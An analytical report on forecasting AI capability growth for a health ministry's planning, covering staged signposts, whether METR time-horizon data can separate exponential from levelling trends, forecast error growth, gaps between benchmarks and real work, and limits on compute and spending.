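The damped forecast is useful for decisions like these. A borrower should check that it could still repay the loan if growth slowed every year or stopped. The ministry needs to check its rules against the undamped forecast and a faster one.

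### Signposts and staged commitments

One objection to planning for every scenario is that a range from stalled to explosive progress rules out almost nothing. An official who hears that the software of 2029 may manage a week of work or outperform every employee still doesn't know what to put in a plan. This objection is hard to answer for a decision that the ministry must make once and can't revise, but it can revise most of its decisions.

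Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are worthwhile in every scenario from those that depend on a particular one. Whether progress stops or speeds up, a ministry needs staff who can test AI software, so it can hire them without deciding which forecast is right. By contrast, waiting to see what happens before retraining workers makes sense only if change is slow. For choices that depend on the scenario, officials can commit in stages and decide in advance which developments, or signposts, should make them move to the next stage.

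The ministry could start now with rules that suit any software, such as those on who is liable for an error and what records the software must keep. It could also draft rules for month-long autonomous work, but wait to bring them into force. Every few months, it would test the newest models on past audits with known results, and the draft rules would take effect once the models completed half of the month-long audits correctly. Annual software contracts would keep its purchases flexible. Because forecast errors grow with time, reviewing the plan each year would also let officials rely on short forecasts instead of one long one.

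Whether this works depends on how early the signpost appears. On METR's curve, with the steepness of 0.7 used earlier, a model's success rate on month-long tasks rises from 50% to 90% after 3.1 doublings of its horizon. That takes about 11 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 22 months if it doubles every seven. Neither is long enough for rules that take three years to write and introduce, but 11 months may be enough to bring finished rules into force. An intelligence explosion would leave less time, possibly almost none.

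Signposts can fail in other ways. METR's older task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so a ministry that had chosen a 40-hour horizon on it as a signal couldn't have told when a model reached it. Officials can also ignore a signpost. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. They conclude that indicators shouldn't trigger responses automatically, because nobody can specify the right response far in advance. But they do recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. At the recent rate, models would reach a two-week horizon around the turn of the year. A reasonable compromise is to require officials to publish a decision by a fixed date once a trigger is met, but let them choose what to decide. Past inaction is a good reason to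 make at least that requirement binding.

Officials also have to check their signposts often enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the International AI Safety Report began issuing updates between editions because a yearly cycle was too slow. A ministry that ran its test audits only once a year could use up all 11 months of notice before learning that the models had passed the halfway mark.

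## Whether the data can tell a steady trend from a levelling one

An official who tests new models every few months will probably be late to detect that progress is levelling off. A curve that is going to flatten looks almost exactly like one that isn't until it nears its inflection point, and measurements of AI are too rough to reveal the small differences before then.

### Why an early sigmoid looks like an exponential

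One way to write a sigmoid is as an exponential with a brake:

sigmoid = exponential / (1 + exponential / ceiling)

While the exponential is far below the ceiling, the divisor is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 9% below it. When the exponential reaches the ceiling, the sigmoid is at its inflection point and half as high as the exponential.

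Both curves in the table start by doubling every 3.6 months, the rate on METR's newest suite. The exponential reaches a horizon of 40 hours in December 2026. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

| Date | Exponential | Sigmoid | Exponential ÷ sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.01 |
| December 2026 | 40 hours | 36 hours | 1.1 |
| June 2027 | 127 hours | 96 hours | 1.3 |
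| December 2027 | 403 hours | 201 hours | 2.0 |
| December 2028 | 4,060 hours | 364 hours | 11 |
| December 2029 | 41,000 hours | 396 hours | 103 |

METR says its horizon estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. A single reading from this sigmoid would therefore be compatible with the exponential until about December 2027. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, so an official could look for slower growth instead. But by December 2026 the sigmoid's doubling time would have lengthened only from about 110 days to 121, and both figures fall within METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, which runs from 107 to 161 days.

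With a ceiling of 400 hours, the late warning would do the health ministry little harm, because models would pass 170 hours, the length of a month-long audit, before the bend showed in the data. A ceiling of 80 hours would be worse, because models would never complete more than about a third of such audits, yet the sigmoid would be at 27 hours today, still within a factor of two of the exponential.

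*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that a forecaster with enough readings can separate the two curves if the errors in those readings are independent. METR's errors aren't independent, because it gives every model the same tasks. If the longest tasks in the suite happen to suit AI, all the newest models will look better than they are.

Each new record rules out any ceiling below it. Claude Opus 4.6's result, for example, ruled out the sigmoid in *Position* by exceeding its ceiling. But a horizon of 40 hours doesn't help us choose between a ceiling of 400 hours and one of 40,000.

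*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. If growth stays exponential, models reach a one-month horizon in about September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. If growth keeps speeding up along a quadratic curve, they reach those horizons in November 2027 and December 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month. The analysis also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date, but the data contained almost no information about that date, so the estimate stayed close to the analyst's starting assumptions.

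### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A fairer test is to compare how well each curve predicts models that were left out of the fit. Epoch AI ran such a test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML's machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier models and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later ones. It then added one more model to the fitted group and repeated the test. On the ECI, the first round used models released up to June 2024.

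The simplest of the eight was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed a line to change slope once, at whatever date best fit the data. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

On three of the measures (the ECI, time horizons and mathematics), Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up, and the two separate lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. This result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from three developers, or daily values that filled the gaps between releases. Without the daily values, a company can seem to be improving faster because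 it releases models more often. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on the conditions of that test, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope might not show up. The disagreement is a good reason not to assume that progress has sped up equally in everything AI does.

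Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated and didn't try a sigmoid. The two fits that allowed a change of slope could have revealed a slowdown, but the separate lines showed acceleration instead. This is good evidence that growth hadn't slowed by April 2026, but it doesn't count against a sigmoid in its early part, which would have predicted the same models about as well as a straight line did.

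Epoch AI also scored the study's predictions only up to twelve months ahead and treated six months as the main test. In the table above, the exponential and the sigmoid differ by a factor of only 1.3 after six months, so a curve could score best on that test and still be wrong by a factor of 100 at three years. Nobody has validated any of the eight curves at three years, the distance the ministry needs, because the record is too short. Even a curve fitted to the ECI as it stood in June 2024 can't be scored at that distance until June 2027, and a line through reasoning models can't be scored until 2028.

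### How forecast errors grow

Other technologies have much longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost histories for 66 of them, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper. For various past dates, they forecast later costs by extending the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

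In their model, a forecast goes wrong in two ways. Every year brings a random shock, and the shocks add up, because next year's progress starts from wherever this year's shock left the technology. If one year's shock has variance K², then τ years of shocks have variance τK². The forecaster also gets the slope slightly wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy yearly changes. The variance of that average is K²/m. An error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. Together:

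error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

(Farmer and Lafond multiply this by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate K as well, but that factor is the same at every distance.)

With seven yearly steps, the bracket is 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 for a one-year forecast and 3 + 9/7 = 4.29 for a three-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.9 times as large at three years as at one. Because these are errors in a logarithm, a forecast typically wrong by a factor of 2 after one year is wrong by a factor of 3.8 after three. Cotra's one-year range for time horizons, whose 80th percentile was 2.7 times its 20th, would widen to a factor of about seven at three years. The factor would reach the earlier figure of 19 only if all the uncertainty were about the slope.

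The actual errors were larger than this simple formula predicts. Good years tended to follow one another, as did bad years, and this clustering roughly doubled the mean squared error. With the amount of clustering that best matched the record, a three-year error is about 2.4 times a one-year error, and Cotra's range widens to a factor of about eleven.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for technologies to fall short of their trends in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This counts against assuming, without a specific reason, that a trend will flatten within three years. They also got better forecasts from longer histories, up to the 16 years that their data let them test properly. For AI, that would favour the long-run doubling time of seven months over the recent one of 3.6 months.

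Farmer and Lafond's model doesn't allow the trend to change. A shock permanently moves a technology's level but leaves the slope the same, so the model includes no plateaus and nothing like the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Farmer and Lafond reply that their historical data include several such breaks in trend, that the measured errors therefore reflect them, and that the breaks weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

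That reply is only partly convincing, because of how they chose their sample. They dropped 13 technologies whose full records showed no clear improvement, among them petrol and nuclear power. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could be dropped for this reason, but a forecaster working while it was still improving wouldn't have known to leave it out. So the measured errors probably understate the danger of a plateau.

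AI has also been improving much faster than any technology in their sample. DNA sequencing, the fastest improver, got about 57% cheaper in a typical year, and its random yearly swings were as large as its average yearly change. METR's horizon has been growing tenfold a year. Faster technologies were generally noisier, so the one-year error for AI may be very large, and the three-year error is a multiple of it. The fast trend in AI is also barely old enough for the formula, which needs more than three past steps. Counting in quarters gives nine steps, and the three-year error is then 2.2 times the one-year error.

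Plotting AI capability against a measure of effort, such as training compute, may be no safer than plotting it against time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

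### Start dates, models and long tasks

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting dates on both its old task suite and its enlarged one. The table projects each trend three years ahead.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Three-year growth | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Three-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48 times | 196 days | 48 times |
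| 2023 | 165 days | 100 times | 131 days | 330 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 1,100 times | 89 days | 5,000 times |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old readings in both cases.)

On the enlarged suite, changing only the start date changes the forecast about a hundredfold. Changing the suite multiplies the forecast from 2024 by almost five, though many of the models and tasks are the same. Even with a 2023 start date and the enlarged suite, METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 110-fold and 1,200-fold growth over three years.

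Neither 2019 nor 2024 is an obviously wrong year to start the trend line, but both have drawbacks. A line from 2019 gives weight to GPT-2, which has little in common with the models of 2026. A line from 2024 rests on fewer models, and a forecaster who picks that year because the curve got steeper then is choosing the data to fit the conclusion. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested that growth had sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's method of sorting models by whether they reason is better, because it relies on a known change in how developers train them.

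The choice of models can also change the shape of the record. For the enlarged suite, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, leaving out some because they were no longer available and others because they had been far behind the frontier. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, adding the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced a visible kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

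The latest readings are the least reliable, and they have the most influence on whether a curve seems to bend. The enlarged suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) tried a range of reasonable alternatives to its own analysis in March, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.2. Almost all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning research tasks that the model had done very well. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.)

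When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its expert guesses are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the estimate for any model that can do them. Correcting for this and leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes.

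METR had published the same figure for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. The corrections would lower Opus 4.5's figure as well, so the match doesn't mean that progress had stopped. But the gain between the two models, which looks like more than a doubling, could be much smaller. METR's own interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster can't tell from an estimate that wide whether progress has begun to speed up or slow down.

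Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty until models can do those too. When METR doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more, the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks, and its interval was wide again. The November suite has much longer tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on it is a working week, so the growth since Opus 4.5 is very unlikely to be a statistical accident. Kinniment and colleagues still warn, in the title of the November update, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

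### Bends that come from the scale

A curve of time horizons can also bend for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI to stay the same as tasks get longer. If each doubling in length beyond one week added twice as much difficulty as before, the horizon would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, and the chart would seem to show a slowdown even if models kept improving at their present pace.

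A model's horizon could also shoot up without a matching gain in ability. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide, while a month of software work usually breaks into parts that people can do in parallel. If that holds for AI, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage far longer projects by handing out the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

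Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because no scale of capability has truly equal steps. This is a fair objection to reading much into the shape of a curve. It matters less to the ministry, which needs to know whether a model can complete a month-long audit, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale.

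Nguyen and Fithian's method offers a partial check. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, then plots that difficulty against the time the task takes a human. They found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes this way. If a similar plot for longer tasks had a kink at 200 hours, a forecaster should distrust any bend in the trend at about that length.

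## Whether the measures reflect real work

A model that can finish a month-long programming task might still fail at a month-long audit of patient records. METR's tasks come from software and AI research, so the health ministry has to judge how far the results apply to hospital work. In autumn 2026, METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI each found that models do worse on messier work than on the usual benchmarks. People disagree about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

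### Why tests are easier than jobs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) offers three reasons why AI keeps overtaking people on benchmarks while its effect on the economy seems to grow more slowly. Benchmark designers mostly pick tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out much of what people do in offices. They also set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a model meets an employer's standard. And developers sometimes train models for particular tests. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October and could verify only one; it judged three to be flawed and had too little information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October).

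Of the differences between benchmarks and real work, automatic grading matters most for a forecast. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a computer can check the answer, so the skills that are easiest for developers to improve are also the easiest for researchers to measure. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, but it warns that these consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check. A trend line through such scores could therefore describe the abilities that are improving fastest rather than AI ability as a whole.

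Many people read METR's chart as a forecast about office work in general. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly sharing it online, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart can't support that conclusion without separate evidence that success at software tasks carries over to other jobs.

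### METR's November update

METR claimed less in its update of 20 November than some news coverage suggested. Kinniment and colleagues claimed in their title only that capabilities relevant to AI research and development "are improving rapidly". Faisal turned this into a headline about AI finishing "a Week's Worth of Human Work". The working week and the doubling time of 3.6 months apply to METR's own tasks, not to a week of nursing, teaching or auditing.

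METR also gave models tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The reports differ on how badly the models did. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. But Newsroom America quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is consistent with the staff finding nothing useful only if a model could clear METR's bar without producing useful work.

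For a three-year forecast, the change since last year matters more than which headline is right. Models are worse at judgment than at code, but their judgment is improving, though two verbal grades a year apart are too little evidence to tell how fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the ministry shouldn't count on having a measured trend in judgment to extrapolate by 2029.

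### What an hour on the chart is worth

Even on METR's software tasks, doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas they assumed only that longer tasks never become easier on average. When they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, their curves were on average more accurate than the straight line by all twelve measures they tried.

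Two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are almost two doublings apart on METR's chart, as far apart as models with horizons of 4 and 15 hours. But the 15-minute model is only slightly more likely than the 4-minute model to succeed at a task of any given length. A forecaster who saw the horizon nearly quadruple would think that AI had improved a great deal, when going from 4 to 15 minutes had taken little improvement.

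METR's chart still seems to track how good models are at these tasks, even where the hours on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a plain ability score based on which tasks it solved, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

In their study, they assume that the tasks are representative of real software work and that the human times mean the same thing from one task to another. They test only whether time predicts difficulty, and it does so well on METR's software tasks. They cite earlier work in which METR found only a weak relationship on tasks about understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If audits are like those tasks, the 170 hours an audit takes a person is a poor predictor of whether a model can do it.

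A success rate can also mislead a buyer. When a model tried the same task several times, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if each attempt had independently succeeded at the predicted rate. So if a model completes half of all month-long audits, a hospital can't assume that a second attempt at a failed audit has an even chance of success, because the model may never get that kind of audit right.

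*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and warns against treating a horizon as a fixed property of a model. A horizon depends on whose times are used as the human baseline, the kind of task, and the mix of attempts available for each model. The same model can therefore have a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks and a much shorter one on office work.

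### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The largest estimate of that difference comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam divides the time horizon that benchmarks predict for a model by the one that its developer observes when employees use AI for their own work:

ratio = horizon projected from benchmarks / horizon on employees' tasks

Naam calculates the numerator by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success. The denominator comes from figures that OpenAI published in November and that Google included in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

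OpenAI described its method in September. An AI classifier sorts the tasks that researchers hand to coding agents by how long each would probably take a person, and OpenAI counts how often the agents succeed in each group. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The human times are estimates too. OpenAI did not time engineers doing the tasks, as METR did for many of its own.

| Projection, at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's horizon | Multiple of Google's horizon |
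|---|---|---|
| From the index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best index score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the last row's projection of 26.7 hours by 133 gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google's. If the first row uses the same company figures, its projections are between six and seven hours. The first row is the fairest comparison, because the last row compares the agents employees were using with the best model available anywhere. The 26.7-hour projection also looks too long, since GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's own tasks is probably about ten hours.

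In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That seems hard to reconcile with the figure of twelve minutes, but the intern works under human direction. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

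The measured horizon also depends heavily on the choice of 80% success. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, a factor of four is more usual. The agents fail at some quick tasks and finish some long ones, depending on the kind of work. For example, they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen, but at only a quarter of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

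OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, as Newsroom America notes. The effect on a forecast depends on whether this gap stays the same size. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by five doublings, or 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continued, the horizon on real work would keep growing more slowly than projected, and adding a fixed delay could not correct the forecast.

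Four months is a short time to measure a trend, though, and the tasks were changing. OpenAI found that its researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work as the agents improved. If they gave agents the easier two-hour tasks in June and the harder ones in October, the success rate could stay flat while the agents got better. The evidence for a large gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing.

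### Three objections to the comparison

Naam takes up three objections, and they differ a lot in how much of the gap they could explain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, because it includes a great deal of mathematics, at which OpenAI's models do especially well. Lee gives Astra 166 overall but 164 for software. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, using the software score would shorten Astra's projected horizon by about a quarter, and a similar correction would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to 25. Results on METR's own tasks don't support the projection either, because they suggest a horizon of about ten hours for Astra at 80% success, longer than the six or seven hours behind Naam's ratio.

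Another possibility is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. But Anthropic's lead on the index is far too small to account for a 33-fold difference in horizon, which would correspond to about 25 points. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 level with Astra in October, and Gemini 4 Argon level with Claude Fable 5.1.

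But the index may not measure what makes a model useful at work. When Hong graded models on Epoch AI's own tasks in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are nearly level on the index. So Anthropic could have less far to go than OpenAI and Google, but outsiders can't tell how much less until Anthropic publishes comparable figures.

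The objection about impossible tasks could explain the most. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to make an idea work that is simply wrong. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's older suite, but real requests come with no such guarantee. If a share q of the requests is impossible, METR's formula becomes

success rate = (1 − q) × sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

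where h is now the agent's horizon on the tasks that can be done. If q is 20% or more, the success rate never reaches 80%, however short the task and however good the agent. If q is 15%, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With the usual steepness of 0.7, that shrinks its 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

If about 15% of the tasks were impossible, OpenAI's figures would also be consistent with each other. An agent with a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours on possible tasks would then complete 46% of all tasks lasting about three hours and 80% of all those lasting 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon on possible tasks would be about 50 minutes, which would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 8. The 15% is only a guess chosen to fit the 46% and 80% figures, which may not describe quite the same tasks. Still, it suggests that impossible tasks could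 account for much of the gap, though a sizeable gap would remain. Comparing horizons at 50% success would be a better test, because a few impossible tasks hardly affect the 50% horizon.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of impossible tasks by testing models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools themselves, and Epoch AI graded them by the standard it applies to people. In an earlier, smaller test, the researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand his own job over to AI. The AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change before the end of the decade.

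Hong and colleagues report that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. In Hong's report of 17 November, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models' failures were mostly errors of judgment. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This would be a serious problem in an audit, because a hospital couldn't rely on the software to detect when its own report was poor.

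On the detailed grades, Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November. If Epoch AI graded both rounds alike, Anthropic's models improved a great deal, yet a count of the tasks that met the standard would be zero in both months and look like a plateau. A strict pass mark can hide years of progress and then make the last step look sudden. But 11 tasks from one small research organisation can't establish a trend, and a hospital can learn little from them about its own work.

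### Signs that practical ability is rising

In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run as fast as they could, with no passing score to reach. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better model therefore helped people finish real work sooner, but a program's running time is easy to check, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that requires judgment.

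OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents useful despite the 12-minute horizon. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers don't pay for the agents and work for the company that sells them. But the fall in attendance can't come from training for the test, because no developer trains a model to reduce attendance at office hours.

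*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a user's impression of Anthropic's newest model after early access. Mollick asks whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe, and will be harder for a hospital to catch. An official can spot an invented diagnosis by opening the patient's file, but an audit that checks every record correctly and misses the one pattern that matters may look fine.

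### What a plateau would then mean

Progress could plateau in real work but not on benchmarks, or the reverse. If developers kept training models mainly on checkable tasks, time horizons might reach new highs every few months while models got no better at deciding what matters in a patient's file. Models might also reach the top score on every existing test and still get better at the parts of a job that no test covers. A ministry that watched only benchmarks would expect too much of the software in the first case and too little in the second.

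People who expect the trend to continue can treat the gap as a delay. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay models reaching 90% success at month-long tasks from mid-2028 to about the start of 2030. With a doubling time of seven months, the date would move from the end of 2029 to late 2032. The smaller, eightfold gap would make the dates spring 2029 and autumn 2031. So even if the trend continues without a break, hospitals might still need someone to supervise the software when the ministry's rules take effect.

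People who expect a plateau are most likely to find one in judgment. Yann LeCun already exempts programming and mathematics from his scepticism, and a sceptic could accept every record on METR's chart while denying that the skill behind it will spread. That position is easier to defend than predicting that the scores will stop rising. METR's grades for evaluation design rose within a year, which counts against it, but nobody has enough measurements to rule it out.

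The gap matters even more to people who expect AI to speed up its own development. At OpenAI, people still choose which ideas to test and which results to believe, and high-level planning remains a tiny fraction of what the company's agents produce. If models write code faster but can't choose experiments, researchers will spend more time choosing them, and how quickly people can think will limit how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 partly depends on AI's research judgment continuing to improve in a straight line.

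Officials who don't want to rely on any of these views can test models on the work itself, as Epoch AI did. Past audits with known results would make good tests for the ministry, though an audit includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether two records contradict each other, but deciding whether the contradiction put a patient at risk takes a clinician's judgment. The ministry should grade the two parts separately, because a model could find nearly every contradiction years before anyone could trust it to identify the dangerous ones.

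## Whether compute, data and new methods will keep growing

The ministry can find out what today's models can do by testing them on old audits. How much models improve by 2029 depends on what developers put into them, mainly chips, money, electricity, training data and new methods. Some of these inputs almost certainly can't keep growing at their present rates for three more years. Slower growth in these inputs would slow progress a great deal if finding new methods takes ever more compute, and much less if researchers can find them without it.

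### Chips

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study for Google DeepMind from September 2025. It forecast that the largest models would use about 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a thousand times as many as the largest models of 2025. Growth has kept to that path so far. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model, and average growth since 2010 at 4.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest model would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations at the start of 2030. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

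The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the capacity added each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also fall to about 2.5-fold a year, because recent additions will make up most of the total. Bogaart and colleagues see some signs that growth in additions is slowing further, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

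Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of it. In 2025, a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed chip capacity while it lasted. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share grows 1.72-fold a year and reaches about 22% in late 2029. Such a run is physically possible, but several companies train frontier models at once, and they all need chips to serve customers too. If no run could use more than a tenth of the world's capacity, training runs would reach that limit around spring 2028. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply, with about 37% fewer doublings a year than before.

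Companies may also need those chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better hardware helps somewhat. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI doesn't expect customer demand to crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less computing to give an equally good answer. That is a good reason to expect companies to keep training large models, but they may still be unable to increase training compute fourfold every year.

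### Money and electricity

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029. Even if it only tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending is doing, it would exceed $1 trillion.

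Part of this money pays for serving customers, who bring in revenue, but Epoch AI found that frontier AI companies' revenues had been growing threefold a year. If a company's costs grow fourfold a year and its revenue threefold, the ratio of costs to revenue rises 2.4-fold in three years, and investors have to cover the difference. Epoch AI calls investment a key uncertainty, although it expects growth to continue until 2030 because automating a large share of work could be worth trillions of dollars. It estimated that the computing cluster for the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion.

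Money therefore looks like the input most likely to fall behind its trend before the end of 2029, though spending could still grow. If Anthropic's spending only doubled each year, it would reach $320 billion in late 2029. If a company could no longer raise money, its researchers could still use the chips it already owned.

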